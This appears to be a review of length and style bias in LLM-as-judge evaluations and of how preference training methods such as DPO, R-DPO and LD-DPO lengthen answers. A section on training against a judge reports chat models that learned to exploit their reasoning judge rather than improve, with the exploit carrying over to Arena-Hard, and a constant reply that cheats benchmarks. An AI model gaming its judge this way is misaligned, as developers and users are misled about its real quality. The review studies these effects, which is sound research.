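### How the scores compare with human votes

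In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to identify what judges reward in longer answers. They split an answer's quality into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers what does not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. They estimated it with conditional entropy, a measure of how much content an answer carries given the prompt.

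To test this, the researchers compared GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers with altered ones, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Answers repeated three times were three times as long but contained no new information, and they won less than half of their comparisons. Biased, illogical or toxic answers also lost heavily, even though their information mass was about the same as that of the normal answers. When the researchers asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat normal ones and normal ones beat concise ones. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments therefore depended on more than length. Llama-3-8B came closer to judging by length alone, and it rated the repeated answers much more favorably than GPT-4 Turbo did.

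Hu and colleagues then asked 25 people from the technology industry to vote on the 805 comparisons. They divided the comparisons into eight batches and gave each batch to five people. The table shows the percentage of the time that each version of GPT-4 Turbo beat the baseline. The third instruction asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
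|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw score was within about 5 points of the human votes each time. The length-controlled score was 24 points too high for concise answers and 17 points too low for the third version. Hu and colleagues concluded that correcting for length after judging is unreliable, because length also affects what people prefer.

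Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, matches lengths before judging. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five baseline answers to every prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a tested answer with the baseline answer from the same range, so a 350-word answer is compared with one of 200 to 400 words. Hu and colleagues also gave these matched pairs to human raters.

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths | Length-controlled score |
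|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 29.6 | 28.4 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 56.0 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 58.9 | 57.8 | 49.4 |

The judge now agreed with people to within about one point. These figures also support a defense of length control, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. It isn't meant to reproduce the votes of people who saw a long answer next to a short one and may like length themselves. The raters clearly did respond to the length of the competing answer, since concise answers' share of their votes rose from 10.8% to 29.6% when the baseline was also short. A fair test of length control therefore compares it with human votes on answers of similar length, and its errors then shrink to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

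The reply works less well for other models. When Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B gave concise answers, their length-controlled scores were 25.7 and 31.0. People gave them 7.2 and 8.6 with matched lengths, so the correction was around 20 points too generous even as an estimate of the score at equal length. Dubois and colleagues also wanted the score to represent human judgment better, and cited a higher correlation with Chatbot Arena as evidence. Both findings can be true, because a correction can improve the ranking of many different models while distorting the score of one that writes unusually short answers.

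AdapAlpaca has its own weaknesses. Its length ranges are so wide that baseline answers in the shortest one average 146 words, so a 40-word answer is still compared with a much longer one. One result is also hard to explain by length. The judge preferred Llama-3-70B's concise answers 11.1% of the time against the original baseline and only 6.1% of the time against the short baseline, although the short baseline answers had themselves won just 20.7% of their comparisons with the originals. Matching lengths also means that a model isn't penalized for answering a simple question in 900 words, because its answer is compared with another of similar length.

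Often there is no single correct length to control for. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. People also differ in the length they want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI answers, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer and 7% for a shorter one.

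*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes putting a word limit in each prompt. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the others as usual. This removes the reward for rambling, but it also tests whether a model can keep to a word limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49% of prompts and won 29%, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct broke it on 10% and won 39%. On the ordinary length-controlled leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo leads 55.0 to 34.4.

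### When every answer is long

The regression can estimate what happens at equal length only if the tested model sometimes writes answers about as long as the baseline's. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check it. If a model always writes longer answers than the baseline, the length-controlled score extrapolates to answers that nobody has observed.

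The five sets of AdapAlpaca baseline answers, all written by GPT-4 Turbo, show where this may start to matter. Hu and colleagues also scored them against the original baseline answers, which average 364 words.

| Average length in words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

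As answers lengthen from 146 to 708 words, the raw score rises by 50 points and the corrected score by only 10, so the correction removes most of the effect. At 913 words, the raw score drops by 4 points and the corrected score by 18. Hu and colleagues think that answers of this length become less consistent, which could explain the 4-point drop. The 18-point drop probably comes from the regression. When almost every answer is far longer than the baseline's, tanh is close to 1 on nearly every prompt, so the length term becomes a constant, like the model term. The regression then fits the data almost equally well whether it attributes the score mostly to the model's quality or mostly to the length of its answers.

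Length control can also err in favour of the model with longer answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate a stronger model, which made its answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate seemed too high, given that its score on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers, rose only from 41.5 to 43.9. The paper suggests prompting such models for both shorter and longer answers, so that the length-control regression has data on both.

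Even with ordinary answers, a developer can raise the length-controlled score by choosing the right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* varied only the word limit given to a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey such limits, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of the difference may be real, since very short answers may be worse. But six points is more than many new training methods claim over DPO, and this model gained them with no further training.

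### How much of DPO's gain is length?

Hu and colleagues measured this directly with Tülu 2, a family of open models available with and without DPO training. DPO made the answers about 40% longer. The table shows how many points DPO added to the win rate.

| Size of model | Gain on AlpacaEval, raw | Gain with matched lengths | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 | 3.2 | 68% |
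| 13 billion | 6.5 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 70 billion | 8.3 | 7.0 | 84% |

Most of DPO's gain in win-rate points remains after matching for length. The relative gain is smaller, because all the models score higher against a baseline of their own length. DPO multiplied the 7-billion-parameter model's raw win rate by 2.3 and its length-matched win rate by 1.5. These comparisons are between DPO and no preference training, so they provide little evidence about the smaller differences between DPO and its successors.

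For those differences, the winner can depend on whether the win rate is raw or length-controlled. Length control removed most of IRPO's largest raw lead over DPO, whereas SimPO, with the better training labels, led DPO only after the correction. SimPO's shorter answers tied DPO's longer ones in raw win rate, which is an advantage for users who want brevity. For users who don't mind reading more, the raw win rate is the better comparison.

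## What do models learn when a judge supplies the training signal?

Length control adjusts a score after training. By then, the way the model writes may already have changed, because the labels and reward models that guide training often favor long answers.

### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in the older two-step method, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. They trained LLaMA-7B models on three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open questions. Stack ranked answers to technical questions by their upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers in a conversation, with different instructions for the good one and the bad one.

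During training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Rewards also rose. To find out how much of that rise came from length, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bin. On WebGPT, gains within bins made up only 2.0% of the total, and the rest came from answers moving to longer bins. The lengths before and after training barely overlapped there, so few bins contained answers from both. In a second run, with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15.1%.

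Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|.$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $L$ is a target length, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, regardless of content. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared the results with the SFT model's answers on 500 prompts. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, so 50% means no improvement.

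| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

In this test, a reward model fitted to tens of thousands of preferences did no better than a formula that counts tokens. Singhal and colleagues point out that the simulated annotators may themselves favour length, but judging by the last row, the annotators seem to have responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%, while the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting kept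 this model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The length bias was stronger in the learned reward than in the labels. The longer answer won only somewhat more than half the time in comparisons labeled by people or upvotes, but among answers to the same prompt, the learned reward's correlation with length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and they became confident mostly about pairs in which the longer answer had won.

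Balancing the data helped in one case, Stack, where the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length gap. The resulting model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with the model from the ordinary run. On RLCD, the reward still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing, and on WebGPT the balanced reward model was barely more accurate than guessing. A reward model for harmlessness did not score longer answers higher, probably because a short refusal is usually harmless.

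### Why DPO lengthens answers

DPO has no separate reward model, but in the same three settings it also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Part of the cause lies in its loss. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, start from the fact that the quantity $g(y)$ in the DPO loss is a sum over tokens:

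$$g(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen answer by 0.01 and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. Then $g(y_w)$ rises by 1 if the chosen answer has 100 tokens and by 3 if it has 300. The same small change per token therefore lowers the loss much more when the chosen answer is long, so good short answers get too little credit.

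Lu and colleagues add that the inflated reward gives long chosen answers a larger share of each update. But a large reward by itself weakens the update, because DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between its two rewards widens. At the start of training, however, every gap is zero and every pair has the same weight, so a chosen answer with 300 tokens contributes three times as many terms to the update as one with 100. The remedy Lu and colleagues propose, SamPO, computes the loss from the same number of randomly drawn tokens in both answers.

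Trained models can write much longer answers than those in their training data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dialogues and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens in HH and 37.9 in TL;DR, while rejected ones averaged 75.7 and 35.2. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

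To see why, Park and colleagues calculated the reward, $\beta g(y)$, that each trained model implicitly assigns to an answer. On the training data, this reward had little or no relation to length. On answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance. The length bias appeared mainly on text unlike the training data, so a developer who checks the rewards only on the training pairs could miss it.

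### Two changes to the loss

Park and colleagues' solution is R-DPO, which the SimPO paper also tested. They subtract a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward and repeat the derivation of DPO, which adds one term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g(y_w) - g(y_l)) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big].$$

When the chosen answer is longer, the extra term is positive, which makes the pair look partly learned already, so training gives it less weight. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term is 1, and the pair's weight at the start of training drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

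On both data sets, the extra term made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. When Park and colleagues compared runs that produced answers of equal length, R-DPO improved the win rate by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. The ordinary DPO runs in this comparison had a beta of 0.5, which kept their answers short by keeping the model close to its starting point. R-DPO could use a much smaller beta and learn more from the data without the extra length.

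The course of training on HH supports this reading. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, its answers kept getting longer, but its win rate did not improve. R-DPO improved steadily over two epochs and ended with a higher win rate and answers little more than half as long. The study covers one small model, but the success of the shorter answers is more convincing because the judge is known to favor longer ones.

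Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, change the likelihood itself. Their method, LD-DPO, counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer and discounts the rest of the longer one:

$$\log \hat{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t > m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad m = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|).$$

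This $\alpha$ is a different setting from the one in R-DPO and lies between 0 and 1. If the answers have 300 and 200 tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the last 100 tokens of the longer answer count half as much as the rest. A value of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and with a value of 0 the extra tokens don't count.

Liu and colleagues justify LD-DPO by arguing that long answers should dominate DPO training, because the slope of the loss with respect to an answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, and long answers have tiny probabilities. But training also changes a tiny probability by tiny amounts, and the two effects cancel. Measured against log-probability, the slopes for the chosen and rejected answers are equal in size. The number of tokens in the sum better explains DPO's sensitivity to length, and LD-DPO does reduce that.

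The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. Brackets show the average answer length in tokens. The judge was an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the training data were UltraFeedback pairs.

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, Base | 6.7 (266) | 7.6 (198) | 7.3 (246) | 10.4 (208) |
| Llama-2-13B, Chat | 25.5 (487) | 26.3 (461) | 26.4 (471) | 28.2 (449) |
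| Llama-3-8B, Base | 12.6 (235) | 12.2 (155) | 10.0 (194) | 16.8 (144) |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 40.2 (393) | 41.1 (318) | 39.1 (374) | 44.0 (308) |
| Qwen2-7B, Base | 10.2 (204) | 8.8 (168) | 12.1 (181) | 12.1 (155) |
| Qwen2-7B, Instruct | 35.6 (437) | 38.9 (365) | 35.1 (430) | 40.9 (356) |

LD-DPO scored 3.6 points higher than DPO on average and shortened answers by 8% to 39%. The reduction in length is better supported than the gain in score, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ for their own method but list only one setting for each of the others, and SimPO trails DPO in three of the six rows. On Arena-Hard, whose reported scores aren't corrected for length, LD-DPO scored about the same as DPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct (28.0 against 27.6) while using 485 tokens per answer instead of 560.

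The best values of $\alpha$ for the three chat models were between 0.3 and 0.6. Ignoring the extra tokens gave worse results, which suggests that the additional text contains some of what people and judges like about longer answers. In another experiment, discounting the extra tokens of only the chosen answers shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's output by 41 tokens, and discounting those of only the rejected answers shortened it by 42. This casts doubt on the idea that long chosen answers are the main cause of verbosity.

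### Shorter answers in Olmo 3

A developer can also keep the loss and change the data. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes chat models trained on preference pairs from two main sources. In one, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a range of models. In the other, an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model was automatically labeled as chosen, and an answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected.

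Chosen answers tended to be longer in both sources, since the judge rated longer answers higher and the larger model wrote longer ones. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in the first source and at least 564 tokens longer in the second. For ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

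DPO on the filtered data produced a model that wrote much shorter answers and scored lower on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems where models tend to do better when they write more. The developers also read and compared the models' answers themselves, in what they call vibe tests. They almost always preferred the model with shorter answers, and chose it despite its lower scores.

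The choice helped in the final stage, reinforcement learning, where the model that had started with shorter answers trained more stably and ended up better. The developers suspect that a concise model can fit more useful reasoning into the limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. They give no counts for the vibe tests and do not describe them as blind, so the tests are weaker evidence than a controlled study with outside readers.

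Reinforcement learning also lowered the leaderboard score while raising the mathematics scores. The 32-billion-parameter chat model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 42.2 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO, then fell to 59.8 after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, its AIME 2025 score rose from 23.3 to 57.9. A team that looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have released the model after DPO and missed this gain.

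### Training against a judge

Researchers noticed judges' length bias early because length is easy to measure. Judges may have other weaknesses that nobody has thought to measure, and models can learn to exploit those too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale, tested this by giving the training judge a fixed standard to imitate.

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these grades to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges gave a grade immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference judge's reasoning.

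Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The models wrote new answers at each of up to 1,200 steps, and training made highly graded answers more likely. At intervals, the small judge and the reference judge graded the models' answers to 1,000 prompts that training had not used. If the small judge was a good substitute for the reference judge, the two grades would rise together.

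When the training judge did not reason, its grades diverged from the reference judge's. Most chat models eventually received the top grade of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the reference judge's grades rose at first and then fell, for every size of training judge. Larger training judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. The fall still happened when training penalized drift from the starting model, and when the training judge received a list of prompt-specific criteria written by the reference judge.

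When reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters supplied the training signal, the reference judge's grades kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. This was a success by the study's own measure, but when the researchers read more than 100 of the outputs, they found that the model had learned to exploit the judge instead of answering better. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to counter the exploit, but it still worked on the reference judge.

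The small judges' accuracy did not predict any of these problems. The table compares some of these judges. Agreement with the reference judge is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Reference judge's grades during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | rise, then fall |
| The same, with criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | rise, then fall |
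| 8 billion, reasoning not learned from the reference judge | 86.0 | rise, then fall |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | keep rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | keep rising |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally often, but training against them had opposite results. Agreement is measured on ordinary answers, while training soon produces answers unlike any the judge has seen. GPT-4's high agreement with people is therefore limited evidence that it is a safe judge to train against.

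The exploit also worked on a public leaderboard. The researchers tested the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge on Arena-Hard v2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, and 39.1% on the hard prompts. They trained a second Llama model with a reasoning judge that compares two answers instead of grading one. Even with Arena-Hard's correction for style, this model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

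GPT-4.1 was not used in training, and the benchmark's prompts and judging method were also different, so the exploit was not specific to one judge. But gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so the result does not show that a judge from another company would have made the same mistake. The two Qwen chat models did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard.

Even an untrained system can succeed in this way. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a model giving the same reply to every prompt could score 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench.

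### What this means for ordinary papers

Most preference optimization papers instead train on a fixed set of pairs, often in a single pass. For example, Liu and colleagues went once through about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The labeller graded those answers before training began and graded nothing the model wrote afterwards, so the model could not learn by trial and error which tricks raised its grade. In the Meta and Yale study, rapid gains under the reference judge came only after hundreds of steps with fresh grades. Neither that study nor the constant reply is evidence that the models in ordinary papers exploit their judges. The risk is greater for methods that repeatedly collect new answers and have a model label them, because they are closer to the study's conditions.

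The milder problem of shared preferences applies to ordinary papers. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo is the default judge for AlpacaEval 2. If both rate long or polished answers higher, a method that fits the labels more closely will score higher even where those features don't make the answers better. Fitting the sound judgments they share also raises the score, so a higher score may mean that the model has learned something useful, but a win rate cannot separate the two effects. A direct relationship between the labeller and the judge can also add preference leakage.

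Choosing settings by leaderboard score is another, weaker way to optimize against a judge, and SimPO's learning rates showed that it can make a model worse at mathematics.

*Olmo 3* makes an unusually direct comparison of different kinds of preference data. The developers trained the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model on each kind and ran nine tests. The right-hand column excludes AlpacaEval 2 and averages the other eight tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and following instructions.

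| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| Data from the previous Olmo generation | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| Newer answers, with GPT-4.1 as the judge | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| The same, with weaker rejected answers | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Large model's answer over small model's, no judge | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| The last two combined | 49.8 | 61.7 |

Switching from the older data to newer answers and a newer judge raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.3 points but lowered the average score on the other tests by 1.7. This would have looked like a major advance on AlpacaEval 2 alone. The developers think the other scores fell because the newer answers were all so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. Those scores recovered when the developers made the rejected answers worse.

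Training on pairs that no judge had labelled brought the model's AlpacaEval 2 score to 46.1, almost as high as training on the judge's labels did, and gave better results on the other tests. A model can therefore learn much of what scores well on the leaderboard just by learning to prefer a stronger model's answers to a weaker one's.

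## Do judges weigh style above correctness?

Headings, bold text and tone can win comparisons, just as length can. If a judge rewards them more than accurate content, a method can climb a leaderboard while its answers become less reliable. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in Arena-Hard with two experiments, one that changed the judge's instructions and one that changed the answers.

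### Separate scores for style and correctness

In the first experiment, the judge gave an overall preference and also compared the answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The researchers let the judge decide how much each criterion should count. The tested models ranged from OPT-125m, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4, with several fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B in between.

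The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores. The figures are averages over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A correlation of 1 means the two scores always rise and fall in proportion.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.04 |
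| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges put style and completeness first. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4, and they think the judges favored it because it answered every prompt in a verbose, didactic and blandly polite way.

The correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion. The same judge gave both the overall preference and the five scores, so the overall preference may have influenced the scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. Style is the vaguest of the five criteria, so its score is the easiest to match to the overall preference. Style scores could therefore correlate almost perfectly with preferences even if correctness had decided every verdict.

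A correlation also doesn't measure how much weight a judge gives a criterion. Among models as different as OPT-125m and GPT-4, good style and accuracy usually go together, so a judge that scored only correctness would still produce a high correlation with style. Conversely, most models had nearly identical safety scores, which limits the correlation with safety however much weight the judge gives it.

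### A wrong fact or a sarcastic tone

The second experiment reduces the halo problem by changing the answers. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their top-scoring model, a Llama-3-8B trained on the Magpie conversation dataset and then with DPO. They made one kind of change at a time to all the answers and had GPT-4o mini judge each version.

For the version with errors, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer, for example by turning a claim that something always holds into a claim that it never does. GPT-4o mini wrote the other versions, with instructions to keep every factual claim. The last column of the table shows what would remain of a score of 40.

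| Change to every answer | Share of score lost | A score of 40 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% | 36.8 |
| One wrong fact | 13% | 34.8 |
| As short as possible | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% | 1.6 |

For someone who needs a technical answer, a rude but correct one is usually more useful than a polite one with an important fact reversed, yet the judge seems to score the polite one higher. But the changes differ in size, since a wrong fact may affect one sentence of a long answer while sarcasm affects every sentence. Shortening an answer as much as possible can also remove useful explanation, even if every claim remains. The experiment includes no human verdicts on the altered answers, and people would probably mark down an obnoxious assistant too.

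The small penalty for errors also has two possible causes. The judge may have detected the wrong fact and given it little weight, or it may have missed the error. Only the first would mean that it weighs style above correctness. The second would be a failure of knowledge or checking, and GPT-4o mini is a small model judging answers to difficult technical prompts. Comparing the judge's correctness scores before and after the change would help separate the two.

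People can be lenient about errors as well. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Tests of newer judges

Two studies from 2026 suggest that judges often miss errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added more and more factual errors to open-ended answers and checked whether the scores fell as errors were added. Judges tracked the errors less reliably than methods that split an answer into sentences and check each one. One of those methods used GPT-4o mini, which was also the judge in the alteration experiment, so the same model may catch an error in a single sentence that it misses when judging a whole answer.

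*RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student mathematics solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing their logic. The judge still misgraded 88.9% of them by at least two points and graded 2.8% correctly. Untidy presentation therefore explains few of these failures.

A good test of a judge includes both changes that should affect the verdict and changes that should not. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a set of tests built this way. The score should stay the same when only the layout of an answer changes, and the judge should reverse its verdict when the content changes enough to make the original verdict wrong. A judge that passes the layout test but fails the content test is missing errors, not favoring formatting.

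Judges do seem to like some formatting more than people do. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six judges, including GPT-4.1, with human votes on a sample of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Their model assumes that the judge's hidden preference for one answer over the other depends on the human preference plus some extra terms:

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = b\,Z_{\text{human}} + \sum_k d_k x_k.$$

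Here $Z_{\text{judge}}$ and $Z_{\text{human}}$ are the two preferences, $b$ is a scale factor, and $x_k$ is the difference between the answers in feature $k$, such as the amount of bold text. If $d_k$ is zero, the judge treats that feature as the voters do.

All six judges favored bold text more than the human voters did (positive $d_k$) and favored length and creativity less (negative $d_k$). For GPT-4.1, the default judge in Arena-Hard v2.0's code, $d_k$ was 0.25 for bold text, −0.54 for length and −0.32 for creativity. One standard deviation more bold text therefore raised GPT-4.1's odds of preferring an answer by about 28% beyond what the human votes predict. GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2's default judge, also favored long answers less than the voters did.

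On technical prompts, Maia Polo and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between judges and voters, but that sample was smaller. Arena-Hard consists largely of technical prompts, so an excess preference for bold text may matter less there than on AlpacaEval 2. The study also used existing answers instead of adding bold text to them, so other differences between the answers could explain part of the result.

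When a judge's verdict is unstable, a heading or a few bold words could be enough to change it. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, showed GPT-4o the same pairs of answers in both orders and asked for a verdict without reasoning. Its choice changed with the order in 58.3% of cases on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. They suggest that the two answers were too similar or that the judge was guessing.

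### Style control for human votes

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced style control, a correction for human votes on Chatbot Arena. Users had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Style control adds four features to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks the models: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements.

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} c_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_k(A)-f_k(B)}{f_k(A)+f_k(B)}\right).$$

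The terms $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the models' scores after the correction, $f_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in an answer, and $c_k$ measures how strongly that feature predicts votes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. But long answers tend to contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients for lists and bold text rose to 0.111 and 0.056.

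The table shows how the correction changed some of the overall ranks.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

After controlling for style, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th on hard prompts, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. Like length control, this correction can discount real quality, and LMSYS planned randomized trials to address the problem.

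The site, now called Arena, later tested a wider definition of style. *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash classified on a five-step scale. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in rank, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. So sarcasm does not always hurt an answer, although nearly every altered answer lost in the experiment by Feuer and colleagues.

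Arena made the style-controlled ranking its default some time after May 18, 2025. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), a Tencent technical report, includes a copy of the leaderboard from that date, which lists the plain rank first and the style-controlled rank second.

Arena-Hard applies the same correction to a judge's verdicts instead of human votes. Its maintainers had added the option by October 2024, according to a copy of their documentation in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms (*Arena-Hard-Auto*). *Decentralized Arena* (2025), which describes another model-judged ranking, reports that controlling for all four features together worked better overall than controlling for any one alone. It measured success by agreement with style-controlled Chatbot Arena, which adjusts for the same features, so some improvement was to be expected.

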